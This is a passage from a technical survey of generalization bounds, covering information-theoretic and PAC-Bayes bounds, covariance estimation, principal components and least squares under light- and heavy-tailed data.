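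For a single predictor, multiplying over the n examples completes the proof. Aminian proved that case earlier in 2026, along with a union bound for finite classes. To handle a nonlinear function such as G, Eshima and colleagues bounded the logarithm of the moment generating function of G − E G by the worst-case sum of the same quantity, computed with one input varying at a time.

The remaining step is to bound how much one example can lower G. Let h* be the predictor with the largest gap when the k-th loss is dropped from the average. Restoring that loss leaves G at most ℓ_{h*}(z_k)/n below its highest possible value. Since h* does not depend on z_k, the bound involves only the p-th moment of one predictor's loss, not the largest loss over the class.

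This also removes the dimension from the fluctuation term. In the Gaussian example above, every predictor has E ℓ² ≤ 1, so the fluctuation is at most 0.03. That matches the concentration theorem for Gaussian inputs, but this bound assumes nothing about the inputs beyond their variance.

The rate in n is the best possible. In the earlier example, the loss equals a large number A with probability 1/(10n) and is 0 otherwise. If A is chosen so that the p-th moment is m_p, the training loss is usually zero, while the expected loss is m_p^(1/p)(10n)^(−(p−1)/p). The upper bound also doesn't conflict with Catoni's lower bound for the plain average, because making the losses in the example for that lower bound nonnegative meant adding a million to each, which raises m₂ to about 10¹².

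The result removes the need for light tails only for showing that expected loss is not far above training loss. It does not bound 𝓡_n, which must still be finite and shrink with n. For linear predictors with a Lipschitz loss, finite variance of the inputs ensures both, but the moment condition on the losses doesn't guarantee them for other classes.

It also doesn't show that training finds a nearly optimal predictor. Let h₀ be the best predictor in the class. The trained predictor has a training loss no higher than that of h₀, so its expected loss is at most the training loss of h₀ plus the bound above. But a few huge losses in the sample can push the training loss of h₀ far above its expected loss. With finite variance alone, Chebyshev's inequality limits this excess to σ/√(nδ), where σ² is the variance of the loss of h₀. A subgaussian or subexponential tail restores the logarithmic dependence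 on 1/δ, and only the loss of h₀ needs to have such a tail.

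## Bounds based on how strongly the predictor depends on its data

A bound for a whole class covers predictors that the algorithm would never choose. Another approach is to analyze the algorithm itself. If it chose a predictor independently of the sample, the average loss on the sample would be an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, so the expected gap between the two would be zero. Any expected gap therefore comes from the dependence between predictor and sample, and a measure of that dependence can bound it.

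### Relative entropy and mutual information

The relative entropy of a distribution P with respect to a distribution Q, also called the KL divergence, is

D(P‖Q) = E_P log(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities or densities. It is zero if P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if P gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under Q.

Let S be the sample and W the predictor that the algorithm chooses, possibly at random. The mutual information I(S; W), or I for short, is the relative entropy of their joint distribution with respect to the product of their marginal distributions. It is zero if the algorithm ignores the sample, and at most log M if it chooses among M predictors.

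The Donsker–Varadhan formula connects relative entropy to moment generating functions. For any function F with E_Q exp(F) finite,

E_P F ≤ D(P‖Q) + log E_Q exp(F).

Let Q_F be the distribution obtained by reweighting Q by exp(F). Then D(P‖Q_F) = D(P‖Q) − E_P F + log E_Q exp(F). Relative entropy is never negative, so E_P F ≤ D(P‖Q) + log E_Q exp(F).

### The bound for subgaussian losses

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, used this formula to bound the expected gap. Write g(w, S) for the expected loss of predictor w minus its average loss on S. Let W̄ have the same distribution as W but be independent of S. Taking F = u·g, with u > 0, gives

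u E g(W, S) ≤ I + log E exp(u g(W̄, S)).

The tail condition enters at the last term and nowhere else. Suppose that the loss of every fixed w has variance proxy s². Then g(w, S) is an average of n independent centred terms, so E exp(u g(w, S)) ≤ exp(s²u²/(2n)). This limit is the same for every w, so it also holds after averaging over W̄. Dividing by u leaves I/u + s²u/(2n), which is smallest at u = √(2nI)/s. Hence

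E g(W, S) ≤ √(2s²I/n).

The same argument with −g bounds the gap in the other direction. For an algorithm that chooses among a million predictors, with s = 1 and n = 10,000, the bound is at most 0.053, close to what the union bound gave. But this bounds only the expected gap. Xu and Raginsky's high-probability version needs a sample size proportional to I/δ + log(2/δ), so a small δ requires a large sample unless I is tiny.

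In their printed proof, they wrongly assume that if the loss of each fixed predictor is subgaussian, so is the loss of the independent pair. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, repeat a counterexample in which the loss is w + z, with z standard Gaussian and w Cauchy. The loss has a variance proxy of 1 for every fixed w, but the loss of the independent pair has no mean. The derivation above avoids this problem by first subtracting each predictor's expected loss.

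### The extra term for subexponential losses

For a subexponential loss, suppose that the centred loss and its negative both satisfy the sub-gamma condition, so that the logarithm of the moment generating function is at most s²u²/(2(1 − cu)) for 0 ≤ u < 1/c. Repeating the argument with u = nt gives

E g(W, S) ≤ I/(nt) + s²t/(2(1 − ct)) for 0 < t < 1/c.

The substitution 1/t = 1/a + c turns the right side into I/(na) + cI/n + s²a/2. Minimising over a > 0 yields

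E g(W, S) ≤ √(2s²I/n) + cI/n.

With I/n = 0.01, s = 1 and c = 2, the bound rises from about 0.14 to about 0.16. The new term exceeds the old one only when I/n is greater than 2s²/c², which is 0.5 here. The subexponential condition therefore loosens the bound only slightly for an algorithm that depends weakly on each example.

### A condition on losses, not on inputs

These theorems constrain the tail of the loss, which can be lighter or heavier than the tail of the inputs, depending on the loss function. The table shows which tail condition a fixed linear predictor's loss satisfies when the inputs and labels have the tails listed in the left column.

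| Inputs and labels | Zero-one loss | Absolute error | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| subgaussian | subgaussian | subgaussian | subexponential |
| subexponential | subgaussian | subexponential | neither, in general |
| Student t | subgaussian | neither | neither |

The zero-one loss has variance proxy at most 1/4 however heavy the tails of the inputs are. Squared error can fail the subgaussian condition even when the inputs are Gaussian. Let x be a standard Gaussian vector and y = ⟨w*, x⟩ plus standard Gaussian noise. The error of predictor w is Gaussian with variance v = 1 + ‖w − w*‖², so its squared error is v times a squared standard Gaussian. That variable is subexponential but not subgaussian, so the condition fails for every w, including w*.

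With s² = 2v² and c = 2v, the subexponential bound becomes v(2√(I/n) + 2I/n). At I/n = 0.01, this is 0.22 if v = 1, but 2.2 if w is at distance 3 from w*, where v = 10. The theorem requires a single pair of constants that works for every predictor the algorithm might output. If the weights can be arbitrarily large, no finite pair exists, even if the algorithm rarely outputs large weights.

This requirement is still common. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) assumes for its main result on unbounded losses that the loss is subgaussian with the same constant for every parameter vector.

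### Averaging over the trained predictor

Bu and colleagues replace the worst predictor by a typical one. Their condition concerns ℓ(W̄, z), the loss of a trained predictor on a fresh example z. If ψ(t) bounds log E exp(t(E ℓ − ℓ)) on some range 0 ≤ t < b, then

E g(W, S) ≤ (1/n) Σ inf_t (I(W; zᵢ) + ψ(t))/t.

The range may be limited, so the theorem covers subexponential losses. It also measures how much W depends on each example separately, using the terms I(W; zᵢ). These terms can be finite even when I(S; W) is infinite, as it typically is when W is a deterministic function of continuous data. Their sum never exceeds I(S; W).

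In their main example, the examples are Gaussian vectors with variance σ² in every direction, the loss is the squared distance ‖w − z‖², and W is the sample mean. Earlier bounds fail because I(S; W) is infinite and the variance of the loss grows without limit as w moves away from the data. But W̄ and z are both Gaussian, so ℓ(W̄, z) is a scaled chi-squared variable. Each I(W; zᵢ) equals (d/2) log(n/(n − 1)), and the bound comes to

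σ²d (1 + 1/n) √(2 log(n/(n − 1))).

For d = 1, σ = 1 and n = 100, this bound is 0.14, while the true gap, 2σ²d/n, is 0.02. The bound falls like 1/√n and the true gap like 1/n, so the ratio between them grows with the sample size. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different assumption, the (η, c)-central condition, under which the bound shrinks at the rate of the mutual information rather than its square root.

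The example works for squared distance because only the lower tail of the loss matters for overfitting, as in the one-sided bound of Eshima and colleagues. For any nonnegative loss, the inequality behind that bound gives ψ(t) = m₂t²/2 for every t ≥ 0, where m₂ = E ℓ(W̄, z)². Inserting this into the theorem of Bu and colleagues yields

E g(W, S) ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2m₂ I(W; zᵢ)).

For nonnegative losses, a finite second moment is enough to bound expected overfitting. A subgaussian or subexponential assumption can still replace m₂ with a smaller constant or allow losses that can be very negative.

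In *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks*, Nadjahi, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) relax the single constant by training the weights within a random low-dimensional subspace and letting the subgaussian constant depend on that subspace. When they also rounded the weights to a few levels, they obtained informative bounds for networks that classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, though these bounds are for the bounded zero-one loss. Once the subspace is fixed, squared distance is a weighted sum of squared Gaussians, and only its lower tail is subgaussian, although the paper calls it subgaussian without that restriction.

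### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds hold with high probability and replace the mutual information by a divergence from a prior. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a distribution π over predictors, the prior. After training, the learner chooses a distribution ρ, which may depend on the sample, and predicts with a random draw from it. The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

u E_ρ g(w, S) ≤ D(ρ‖π) + log E_π exp(u g(w, S)).

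The last expectation depends on the sample but not on ρ. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds 1/δ times its own mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ at once,

E_ρ g(w, S) ≤ [D(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) + Ψ(u)]/u, where Ψ(u) = log E_π E_S exp(u g(w, S)).

As before, the tail condition matters only through its bound on the exponential moment. A subgaussian loss gives Ψ(u) ≤ s²u²/(2n) for every u, and a subexponential loss gives Ψ(u) ≤ s²u²/(2n(1 − cu/n)) for u < n/c. The best u gives the same two bounds as in the previous derivations, with D(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) in place of I. For n = 10,000, δ = 1% and a divergence of 95, they are again about 0.14 and 0.16. The learner must fix u in advance, but can try several values with a union bound, which loosens the result.

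Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026) point out in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_{\alpha}$* that the average of D(ρ‖π) over samples equals I(S; W) plus the divergence of W's overall distribution from π. A badly chosen prior π therefore increases this average, and no prior brings it below I(S; W).

If the algorithm is deterministic and its output continuous, the divergence can be infinite for every prior. Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, avoid this by splitting the sample into blocks of m examples and measuring how much W depends on each block. For estimating the mean of a Gaussian variable with variance 1, with squared error capped at 1, they bound the expected gap by ½√(1/(2(n − m))). This is 0.036 for n = 100 and m = 1, where the standard bound is infinite. They also prove that, in general, no high-probability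 version of these block bounds can combine a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ with a rate faster than 1/log n. Their counterexample is an algorithm that overfits drastically on rare samples and has zero loss otherwise. Its losses lie between 0 and 1, so no tail condition can rule it out.

### Letting the scale depend on the predictor

In PAC-Bayes bounds, Ψ averages over the prior, so the scale of the loss may vary between predictors as long as the average is finite. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, assume that predictor w has outputs of size at most a_w and that the loss is Lipschitz in the output. For Lipschitz constant 1, Hoeffding's lemma gives

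Ψ(u) ≤ log E_π exp(u²a_w²/(2n)).

For linear predictors on inputs of length at most R, a_w = R‖w‖. If the prior draws the d weights independently from a Gaussian with variance τ², the right side is −(d/2) log(1 − u²R²τ²/n), which is finite for u < √n/(Rτ). Choosing u = √(n/d)/(Rτ) makes it about 1/2, so it contributes about ½Rτ√(d/n) to the bound. Lemire Paquin and colleagues report the same square-root dependence on the dimension, which improves on an earlier result by Haddouche and others. Their approach allows unbounded weights but requires each predictor to have bounded outputs, which rules out linear predictors on Gaussian inputs.

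Squared error resists this approach too. In the regression example above, the expectation over samples is exactly

E_S exp(u g(w, S)) = exp(uv)(1 + 2uv/n)^(−n/2).

Since v grows like ‖w‖², this grows like exp(u‖w‖²), up to lower-order terms in the exponent, while the prior density falls like exp(−‖w‖²/(2τ²)). So Ψ(u) is infinite for every u > 1/(2τ²), whatever the sample size, and the bound can't fall below 2τ²(D(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ)) unless the prior narrows as n grows or excludes large weights. Each loss has a subgaussian lower tail, but the scale of that tail varies too much across the prior to prevent this.

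### When the tails are heavier than exponential

Mutual information stops being a useful measure just beyond the subexponential class. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers M independent scores with P(X ≥ t) = exp(−t^θ) for some θ < 1. The learner selects the highest score with probability of order 1/log M and otherwise selects one at random.

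For θ = 1/2, each score has mean 2. If the probability is exactly 1/log M, the mutual information between scores and choice is 0.74 for a million candidates and 0.84 for a trillion, and it never exceeds 1. The mean of the selected score exceeds 2 by about 15 for a million candidates and 29 for a trillion. In general, this excess grows at least like (log M)^(1/θ − 1). At θ = 1 it stays bounded, as the subexponential bound requires.

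The high scores here correspond to very negative losses, so the example is consistent with the bound for nonnegative losses. The example matters when a learner maximises an unbounded reward. For instance, language models are often fine-tuned against a learned reward with a limit on the relative entropy from the original model. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that, for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily large mean at arbitrarily small relative entropy. This cannot happen if the reward is subexponential, because the Donsker–Varadhan formula then limits the increase in the mean.

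Their remedy is Rényi divergence, (1/(α − 1)) log E_Q (p/q)^α with α > 1, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. If I_α is the corresponding mutual information and K bounds the tail norm of every score, then

E|X_W| ≤ K(2^(1/θ)(I_α + C)^(1/θ) + 2),

where C depends only on α and θ. This holds for every θ > 0, but the right side doesn't vanish when the choice ignores the data. In a numerical example with θ = 1/2, in which a learner selects a point on a circle, a refined version of the bound gave about 72, against 832 for a uniform bound over all points. The true value was at most 0.18.

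Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues dispense with exponential moments altogether. Let r be the joint density of S and W divided by the density under independence. The expected gap equals E[g(W̄, S)(r − 1)], and Hölder's inequality separates the two factors. If the centred loss of every predictor has a q-th moment of at most M_q^q, for some q between 1 and 2, then

|E g(W, S)| ≤ 2^(1/q) M_q V_α n^(−(1 − 1/q)), with 1/α + 1/q = 1,

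where V_α averages the α-th moment norm of r − 1 over W̄. For q = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), as for median-of-means. At q = 2, a finite variance σ² suffices for the bound σV₂/√n.

They also compared estimated bounds with the observed gap for networks trained on two MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10. With zero-one loss, most versions were close to the observed gap, and one was about twice as large. With cross-entropy, capped to keep it bounded, that version was 7 to 28 times the gap on MNIST. These experiments don't test the heavy-tailed bound, because both losses are bounded and the estimates don't depend on α.

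A bound that uses only moments depends on V₂, which can be much larger than the mutual information. Suppose the sample determines which of M equally likely candidates the algorithm chooses. Then, under independence, r equals M with probability 1/M and 0 otherwise, so V₂ = √(M − 1), while the mutual information is log M. For a million candidates with σ = 1 and n = 10,000, the variance-only bound is 10, compared with 0.053 for subgaussian losses with s = 1.

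## Covariance estimation, principal components and least squares

Most of the methods so far are hard to apply to squared error because its slope is unbounded. Linear predictors allow a more direct approach. The average squared error of ⟨w, x⟩ as a prediction of y is a quadratic function of w, whose coefficients are averages of products of two coordinates of the pair (x, y). If the sample estimates these averages accurately in every direction, it also estimates the squared error of every linear predictor accurately.

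For the inputs alone, the averages form the sample covariance matrix C_n, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the sample, which estimates C = E xxᵀ. For a unit vector v, the number vᵀC_n v is the average of ⟨xᵢ, v⟩². The estimation error in the worst direction is therefore

‖C_n − C‖ = sup_v |(1/n) Σ ⟨xᵢ, v⟩² − E⟨x, v⟩²|.

A linear change of coordinates turns C into the identity matrix I, so it is enough to study isotropic inputs. At least d examples are necessary, because with fewer, some direction is orthogonal to every input and has zero variance under C_n.

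### The covering argument for subgaussian inputs

If x is subgaussian, then ⟨x, v⟩² is subexponential for each fixed v, and Bernstein's inequality bounds the error of the sample covariance in that direction. Vershynin replaces the sphere with a finite net to cover all directions at once.

If we pick unit vectors in R^d one at a time, each more than 1/4 away from all the earlier ones, until no more fit, then every unit vector lies within 1/4 of one we picked. Balls of radius 1/8 around the picked vectors don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 9/8. Comparing volumes shows that we picked at most 9^d vectors.

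The error on the net controls the error everywhere. Write A = C_n − I, let v be the direction where |⟨Av, v⟩| reaches its maximum ‖A‖, and let u be the nearest point of the net. Then

⟨Av, v⟩ − ⟨Au, u⟩ = ⟨Av, v − u⟩ + ⟨A(v − u), u⟩,

and each term on the right is at most ‖A‖/4 in size. So |⟨Au, u⟩| is at least ‖A‖/2. Bernstein's inequality at each point of the net and a union bound now give, for an absolute constant c,

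P(‖C_n − I‖ ≥ ε) ≤ 9^d · 2 exp(−cn min(ε²/K⁴, ε/K²)).

For small ε, a sample size of order K⁴(d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough. The confidence term log(1/δ) is added to the dimension here, whereas it multiplied the dimension in the bounds based on the length of x.

With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the error is of order √(d/n) = 0.1. For Gaussian inputs and δ = 1%, the covering argument combined with the earlier bound for squared Gaussians gives an explicit upper bound of 0.69. The true error is about 0.21, because the largest eigenvalue of C_n is close to (1 + √(d/n))² = 1.21.

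The union bound requires the failure probability in each direction to be no more than about 10⁻⁹⁷. Light tails make this possible with a practical sample size. The same argument using Chebyshev's inequality would require a sample size of order 9^d.

A large subgaussian norm can make the bound far too pessimistic. For the earlier example of √d times a random coordinate direction with a random sign, K⁴d is about 47,000 when d = 100. In this example C_n is diagonal, and its j-th entry is d times the share of inputs along axis j. An accurate estimate therefore only requires seeing every axis often enough, which takes on the order of d log d examples, or about 460 ignoring the dependence on ε. *The lower tail of random quadratic forms* (Oliveira, 2013) cites a theorem of Rudelson that gives the same order for every isotropic vector whose length is at most a constant times √d.

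### Subexponential inputs and the long road back to order d

Now take the earlier Gaussian vector whose random scale gives every projection a Laplace distribution with variance 1. Then

P(⟨x, v⟩² ≥ t) = exp(−√(2t)),

so Bernstein's inequality no longer applies. A single squared projection of about nε is enough to move the average by ε. For the union bound to work, the probability of such a value must be below 9^(−d), so n must be at least about 2.4d²/ε. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 240,000 examples. A sharper inequality for single directions wouldn't help, because exp(−√(2nε)) is the actual probability of one such value.

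The waste comes from the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities for all directions even though large projections in different directions mostly come from the same few long inputs. The longest of the 10,000 inputs in this example has squared length around d log n, or 920, so it adds at most about 0.09 to the average in any direction.

Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits asked how many samples covariance estimation needs for log-concave vectors while studying algorithms that compute the volume of a convex body. They proved a bound of order d². Bourgain lowered it to d log³ d, and others lowered it to d log² d and then d log d. Adamczak, Litvak and colleagues reached order d in *Quantitative estimates of the convergence of the empirical covariance matrix* (2009), with an error of √(d/n) log(2n/d) up to constants. They removed the logarithm from the error in *Sharp bounds on the rate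 of convergence of the empirical covariance matrix* (2010).

The 2010 theorem has two conditions. Every projection must have subexponential norm at most ψ, and, except with probability exp(−√d), no input in the sample may be longer than K√d · (n/d)^(1/4), where K is now a constant for the lengths. At that length, one input adds K²√(d/n) to the average in its own direction, which is exactly the error the theorem aims for. The conclusion is that

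‖C_n − I‖ ≤ c(ψ + K)²√(d/n)

with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−c′√d), for absolute constants c and c′. Isotropic log-concave vectors satisfy both conditions with constants free of dimension, the second by a theorem of Paouris on their lengths.

The proof caps each |⟨xᵢ, v⟩| at a level B of order ψ log(5n/d), then treats the capped squares and the excess separately. The capped squares are bounded and have variance at most of order ψ⁴, so a net argument with Bernstein's inequality for bounded variables gives an error of order ψ²√(d/n). The expected excess is negligible.

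That leaves the excess in the sample, where the union bound failed before. Adamczak and colleagues control it with a statement about groups of inputs. With high probability, for every m and every direction, the squared projections of any m inputs add up to at most a constant times

ψ²d + ψ²m log²(2n/m) + max‖xᵢ‖².

If m inputs all have projections above B in one direction, the squares of those projections add up to at least B²m. This exceeds the middle term, so the other two terms must account for the sum. Divided by n, the excess is of order ψ²d/n plus the contribution of the longest input.

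This statement holds because inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, so no single direction can align with many of them. The 2009 paper's proof splits a group of inputs into two parts. Given the first part, any fixed combination of its inputs is a fixed vector, and the inputs in the second part have subexponential projections onto it. The proof handles combinations with a few large coefficients separately from those with many small ones, so that each union bound covers no more vectors than the tail at that scale allows.

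### Inputs with only a few moments

Once the longest input has its own term, the subexponential condition on projections is much stronger than necessary. Suppose the p-th moment of every projection is bounded for some p > 4. Tikhomirov (2016), in *Sample covariance matrices of heavy-tailed distributions*, proved that for n ≥ 2d and with probability at least 1 − 1/d,

‖C_n − I‖ ≤ c (max‖xᵢ‖²/n + √(d/n)),

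where c depends only on p and the moment bound. For p between 2 and 4, the second term becomes (d/n)^(1−2/p) log⁴(n/d). Tikhomirov suspects that the logarithmic factor is unnecessary.

Having few bounded moments increases the error through the term for the longest input. An example is a vector of d random signs multiplied by an independent scalar whose square is n^(2/p) with probability 1/n and about 1 otherwise. The p-th moments of its projections stay bounded as n grows. But with probability about 63%, a sample of n such inputs contains at least one of squared length dn^(2/p), which alone contributes dn^(2/p)/n in its own direction. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, this contribution is 1 for p = 4, 0.22 for p = 6 and 0.1 for p = 8, the last of which is no more than the unavoidable √(d/n).

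*Sharp Debiasing for Smooth Functional Estimation in Banach Spaces* (2026) proves a lower bound of this form for general covariance matrices, with d replaced by the effective rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of C divided by the largest one. It also cites a result of Koltchinskii and Lounici that the effective rank replaces d in the error for Gaussian inputs. Data that vary mainly in a few directions therefore need far fewer than d examples to make the error small relative to ‖C‖.

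Truncation is a natural remedy because a few long inputs cause the problem. *User-Friendly Covariance Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2018) uses simulations to compare the plain sample covariance with two truncated versions, one truncated entry by entry and the other through the eigenvalues. The plain version had the largest average error and the highest variability in every setting.

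Subgaussian inputs still give higher confidence, because the failure probability can be as small as e^(−d) without changing the order of the error, while Tikhomirov's result only guarantees that it is at most 1/d.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis summarises data by the top eigenvectors of C_n, the directions in which the sample varies most. Vershynin's version of the Davis–Kahan inequality bounds the sine of the angle between an eigenvector of C and the corresponding eigenvector of C_n by 2‖C_n − C‖/δ, where δ is the gap between that eigenvector's eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue of C.

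For example, let half the inputs come from a Gaussian cluster centred at μ and half from one centred at −μ, each with covariance I. The top eigenvector of C points along μ, and its eigenvalue exceeds the rest by ‖μ‖². Vershynin states that if n is at least a constant times d and ‖μ‖ is at least a constant, sorting the points by the sign of their projection onto the top eigenvector of C_n misclassifies at most 1% of them, with probability 0.99. The clusters have a diameter of order √d, far larger than the distance between their centres.

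Maurer and Pontil bound a different quantity, the reconstruction error ‖x − Px‖², where P projects onto a k-dimensional subspace. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reconstruction error exceeds the sample average by at most

16e(√k + 1) L² √(2 log(2/δ)/n)

for every such subspace at once, where L is the subgaussian norm of the length ‖x‖ and n ≥ log(1/δ) ≥ log 2. The proof writes the reconstruction error as ‖x‖² minus the inner product of the matrices P and xxᵀ. As a list of numbers, P has length √k and xxᵀ has length ‖x‖². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then reduces the problem to averages of subexponential variables, which their general inequalities cover. If ‖x‖ were only subexponential, ‖x‖² need not be, and this proof would fail.

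The theorem holds even in infinitely many dimensions, but L² is about d for isotropic inputs. With standard Gaussian inputs, d = 100, n = 10,000, k = 5 and δ = 1%, the bound is about 460, while the expected reconstruction error is 95. The covariance error of 0.21 gives a bound of about 1.4. The projection contributes k · 0.21 = 1.05 of this, and the average squared length contributes the rest.

Only overfitting matters here, and reconstruction errors are never negative, so the one-sided bound of Eshima and colleagues applies as well. The Rademacher complexity of the class is at most √(k E‖x‖⁴/n), by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step, and the gap is therefore at most

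(2√k + √(2 log(1/δ))) √(E‖x‖⁴/n).

For the Gaussian example this is 7.6. It requires a finite fourth moment of the length and no condition on the tail.

### Least squares needs only the lower tail

Least squares chooses the weights ŵ that minimise the average squared error on the sample. Let w* be the best linear predictor and ξ = y − ⟨w*, x⟩ its error. If C_n is invertible, then

ŵ − w* = C_n⁻¹ (1/n) Σ ξᵢxᵢ.

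For isotropic inputs, the expected squared error of ŵ exceeds that of w* by ‖ŵ − w*‖². If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of C_n, this excess is at most ‖(1/n) Σ ξᵢxᵢ‖²/λ². When ξ is independent of x with variance σ², the numerator has expectation σ²d/n, the desired rate. C_n enters this bound only through λ, which must not be close to zero, so an input that makes C_n too large in some direction does not weaken the bound.

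The small-ball method, due to Shahar Mendelson and set out in *Learning without Concentration* (2014), bounds λ from below with almost no condition on the tails. It assumes that for some κ, θ > 0 and every unit vector v,

P(|⟨x, v⟩| ≥ 2κ) ≥ θ.

The projections ⟨xᵢ, v⟩ must not almost always be tiny, but they can be arbitrarily large. If a fraction q of the inputs has |⟨xᵢ, v⟩| ≥ κ, then the average of ⟨xᵢ, v⟩² is at least κ²q. We can therefore bound the average from below by counting the inputs that meet this threshold, and the count is at most the number of inputs however heavy the tails are.

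The tools for bounded losses now make the count uniform over all directions. Replace the indicator of |t| ≥ κ by a function that is 0 for |t| ≤ κ, rises linearly, and equals 1 for |t| ≥ 2κ. Its slope is at most 1/κ. Symmetrisation, the contraction theorem and McDiarmid's inequality show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every direction

q ≥ θ − (2/κ)√(d/n) − √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

Once n exceeds a suitable multiple of d, λ is at least κ²θ/2.

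The assumption itself follows from a comparison of the first two moments. If E⟨x, v⟩² = 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, for c ≤ E|⟨x, v⟩|,

P(|⟨x, v⟩| ≥ c) ≥ (E|⟨x, v⟩| − c)².

For a multivariate Student t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to be isotropic, every projection onto a unit vector has mean absolute value 2/π. Taking c = 1/π ≈ 0.32 shows that each projection exceeds c in absolute value with probability at least 0.10. So although this distribution has an infinite fourth moment, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix used in least squares is still bounded away from zero with high probability, given enough samples.

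With slightly more moments, Oliveira obtained a bound that approaches the correct value of 1. Suppose that √(E⟨x, v⟩⁴) ≤ h E⟨x, v⟩² for every v. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

vᵀC_n v ≥ (1 − 7h√((d + 2 log(2/δ))/n)) vᵀCv for every v.

This bound has the same form as the subgaussian bound but holds on one side only. For a fixed v, it follows from the earlier lower-tail bound for averages of nonnegative variables. Covering all directions at once is harder, because passing from a net to the whole sphere requires an upper bound on C_n, and a fourth-moment assumption is too weak to give an upper bound of the right order.

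Oliveira uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula instead of a net. In isotropic coordinates, the proof replaces each direction v with a Gaussian distribution centred at v with variance 1/d in every direction. Its relative entropy with respect to the same Gaussian centred at the origin is d/2, which takes the place of the logarithm of the net's size. Averaging over the Gaussian adds a term involving the average squared length of the inputs. A few long inputs could make this term too large, so the proof shortens them first. Shortening inputs can only lower vᵀC_n v, so a lower bound for the shortened inputs also holds for the originals.

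The constants matter at moderate sample sizes. For d = 100 and δ = 1%, Oliveira's bound for Gaussian inputs, where h = √3, is positive only when n exceeds about 16,000. For the Gaussian vector with Laplace projections, where h = √6, Oliveira's theorem gives λ ≥ 0.43 at n = 100,000, while the small-ball bound above gives only about 0.03. Mendelson (2017, *Extending the small-ball method*) improved the small-ball method so that its lower bound also comes close to the true value, and dropped the requirement that every function in the class satisfy the same small-ball condition.

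These results are the main argument against assuming light tails for least squares. Oliveira proved an error bound of the usual order σ²d/n assuming only finitely many moments of x and y, whereas earlier bounds of this kind assumed infinitely many. However, the noise term (1/n) Σ ξᵢxᵢ is still an average, so its tails affect the guarantee. With finite variance alone, Markov's inequality bounds its squared length by σ²d/(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ, while subgaussian inputs and noise give a bound of order σ²(d + log(1/δ))/n. Light tails therefore improve the dependence on δ, as they did for the average loss of a single predictor.

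The small-ball condition can also fail for bounded inputs. For the scaled coordinate vectors, the projection onto an axis is zero with probability 1 − 1/d, so θ is at most 1/d. With d = 10,000 and 50,000 examples, about 67 axes don't appear in the sample, and λ is zero. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) uses a version of the condition for projections onto subspaces, which does not require independent coordinates.

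### Sparse regression

If d exceeds n, the smallest eigenvalue of C_n is zero, and least squares has no unique solution. Learning is still possible if w* has only s non-zero weights, with s much smaller than n. The lasso adds a multiple of Σ|wⱼ| to the squared error, which favours sparse weights. Its analysis requires C_n to be bounded below only on vectors for which some s coordinates contribute at least a fixed share of the sum of absolute values.

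Lecué and Mendelson, in *Sparse recovery under weak moment assumptions* (2014), studied a method closely related to the lasso for noiseless data. They assumed a small-ball condition on sparse directions and a bound on the moments of each coordinate up to an order of about log d. They showed that on the order of s log(d/s) examples are then enough to recover w* exactly, the same order as for Gaussian inputs. They also proved that the number of moments can't be reduced by more than a factor of about log log d.

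A short calculation suggests why log d is the natural number of moments to control. Let p = log d, which is about 14 for a million coordinates, and suppose (E|xⱼ|^p)^(1/p) ≤ Kp for every coordinate. By Markov's inequality, |xⱼ| exceeds e²Kp with probability at most e^(−2p) = d^(−2). By a union bound, the probability that any of the d coordinates exceeds this threshold is at most 1/d. Higher moments describe events too rare to matter in such a bound.

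Oliveira proved a related result for the lasso that allows relatively heavy tails if s log d is small compared with n. The result applies after rescaling each coordinate by its size in the sample, which is common practice anyway.

### Gradients have heavier tails than inputs

Many learners minimise squared error by gradient descent instead of solving for ŵ directly. For one example, the gradient of ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)² with respect to w is (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x. Its projection onto a unit vector v is

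(⟨w, x⟩ − y)⟨x, v⟩.

If inputs and labels are subgaussian, this is a product of two subgaussian variables, so it is subexponential but generally not subgaussian. At w = w* with Gaussian inputs and independent Gaussian noise, it is the product of two independent Gaussians, and its tail is of order exp(−t/σ).

The covariance matrix of the gradients is harder to estimate than that of the inputs because it averages squares of these products. Even for Gaussian data, its entries have tails like exp(−√t), and the simple covering argument failed for tails this heavy.

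Su and Xu (2019) met this problem in *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning*, where they designed a training method for data spread over many computers, some of them malicious. Their proof requires a bound on the sample covariance of the gradients that holds for all w at once, because w depends on the data. An earlier result of this kind assumed subgaussian gradients, which excludes linear regression. Existing inequalities for subexponential vectors gave a bound far from the best possible, so Su and Xu proved a new one.

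### Light tails in a lower bound on sample size

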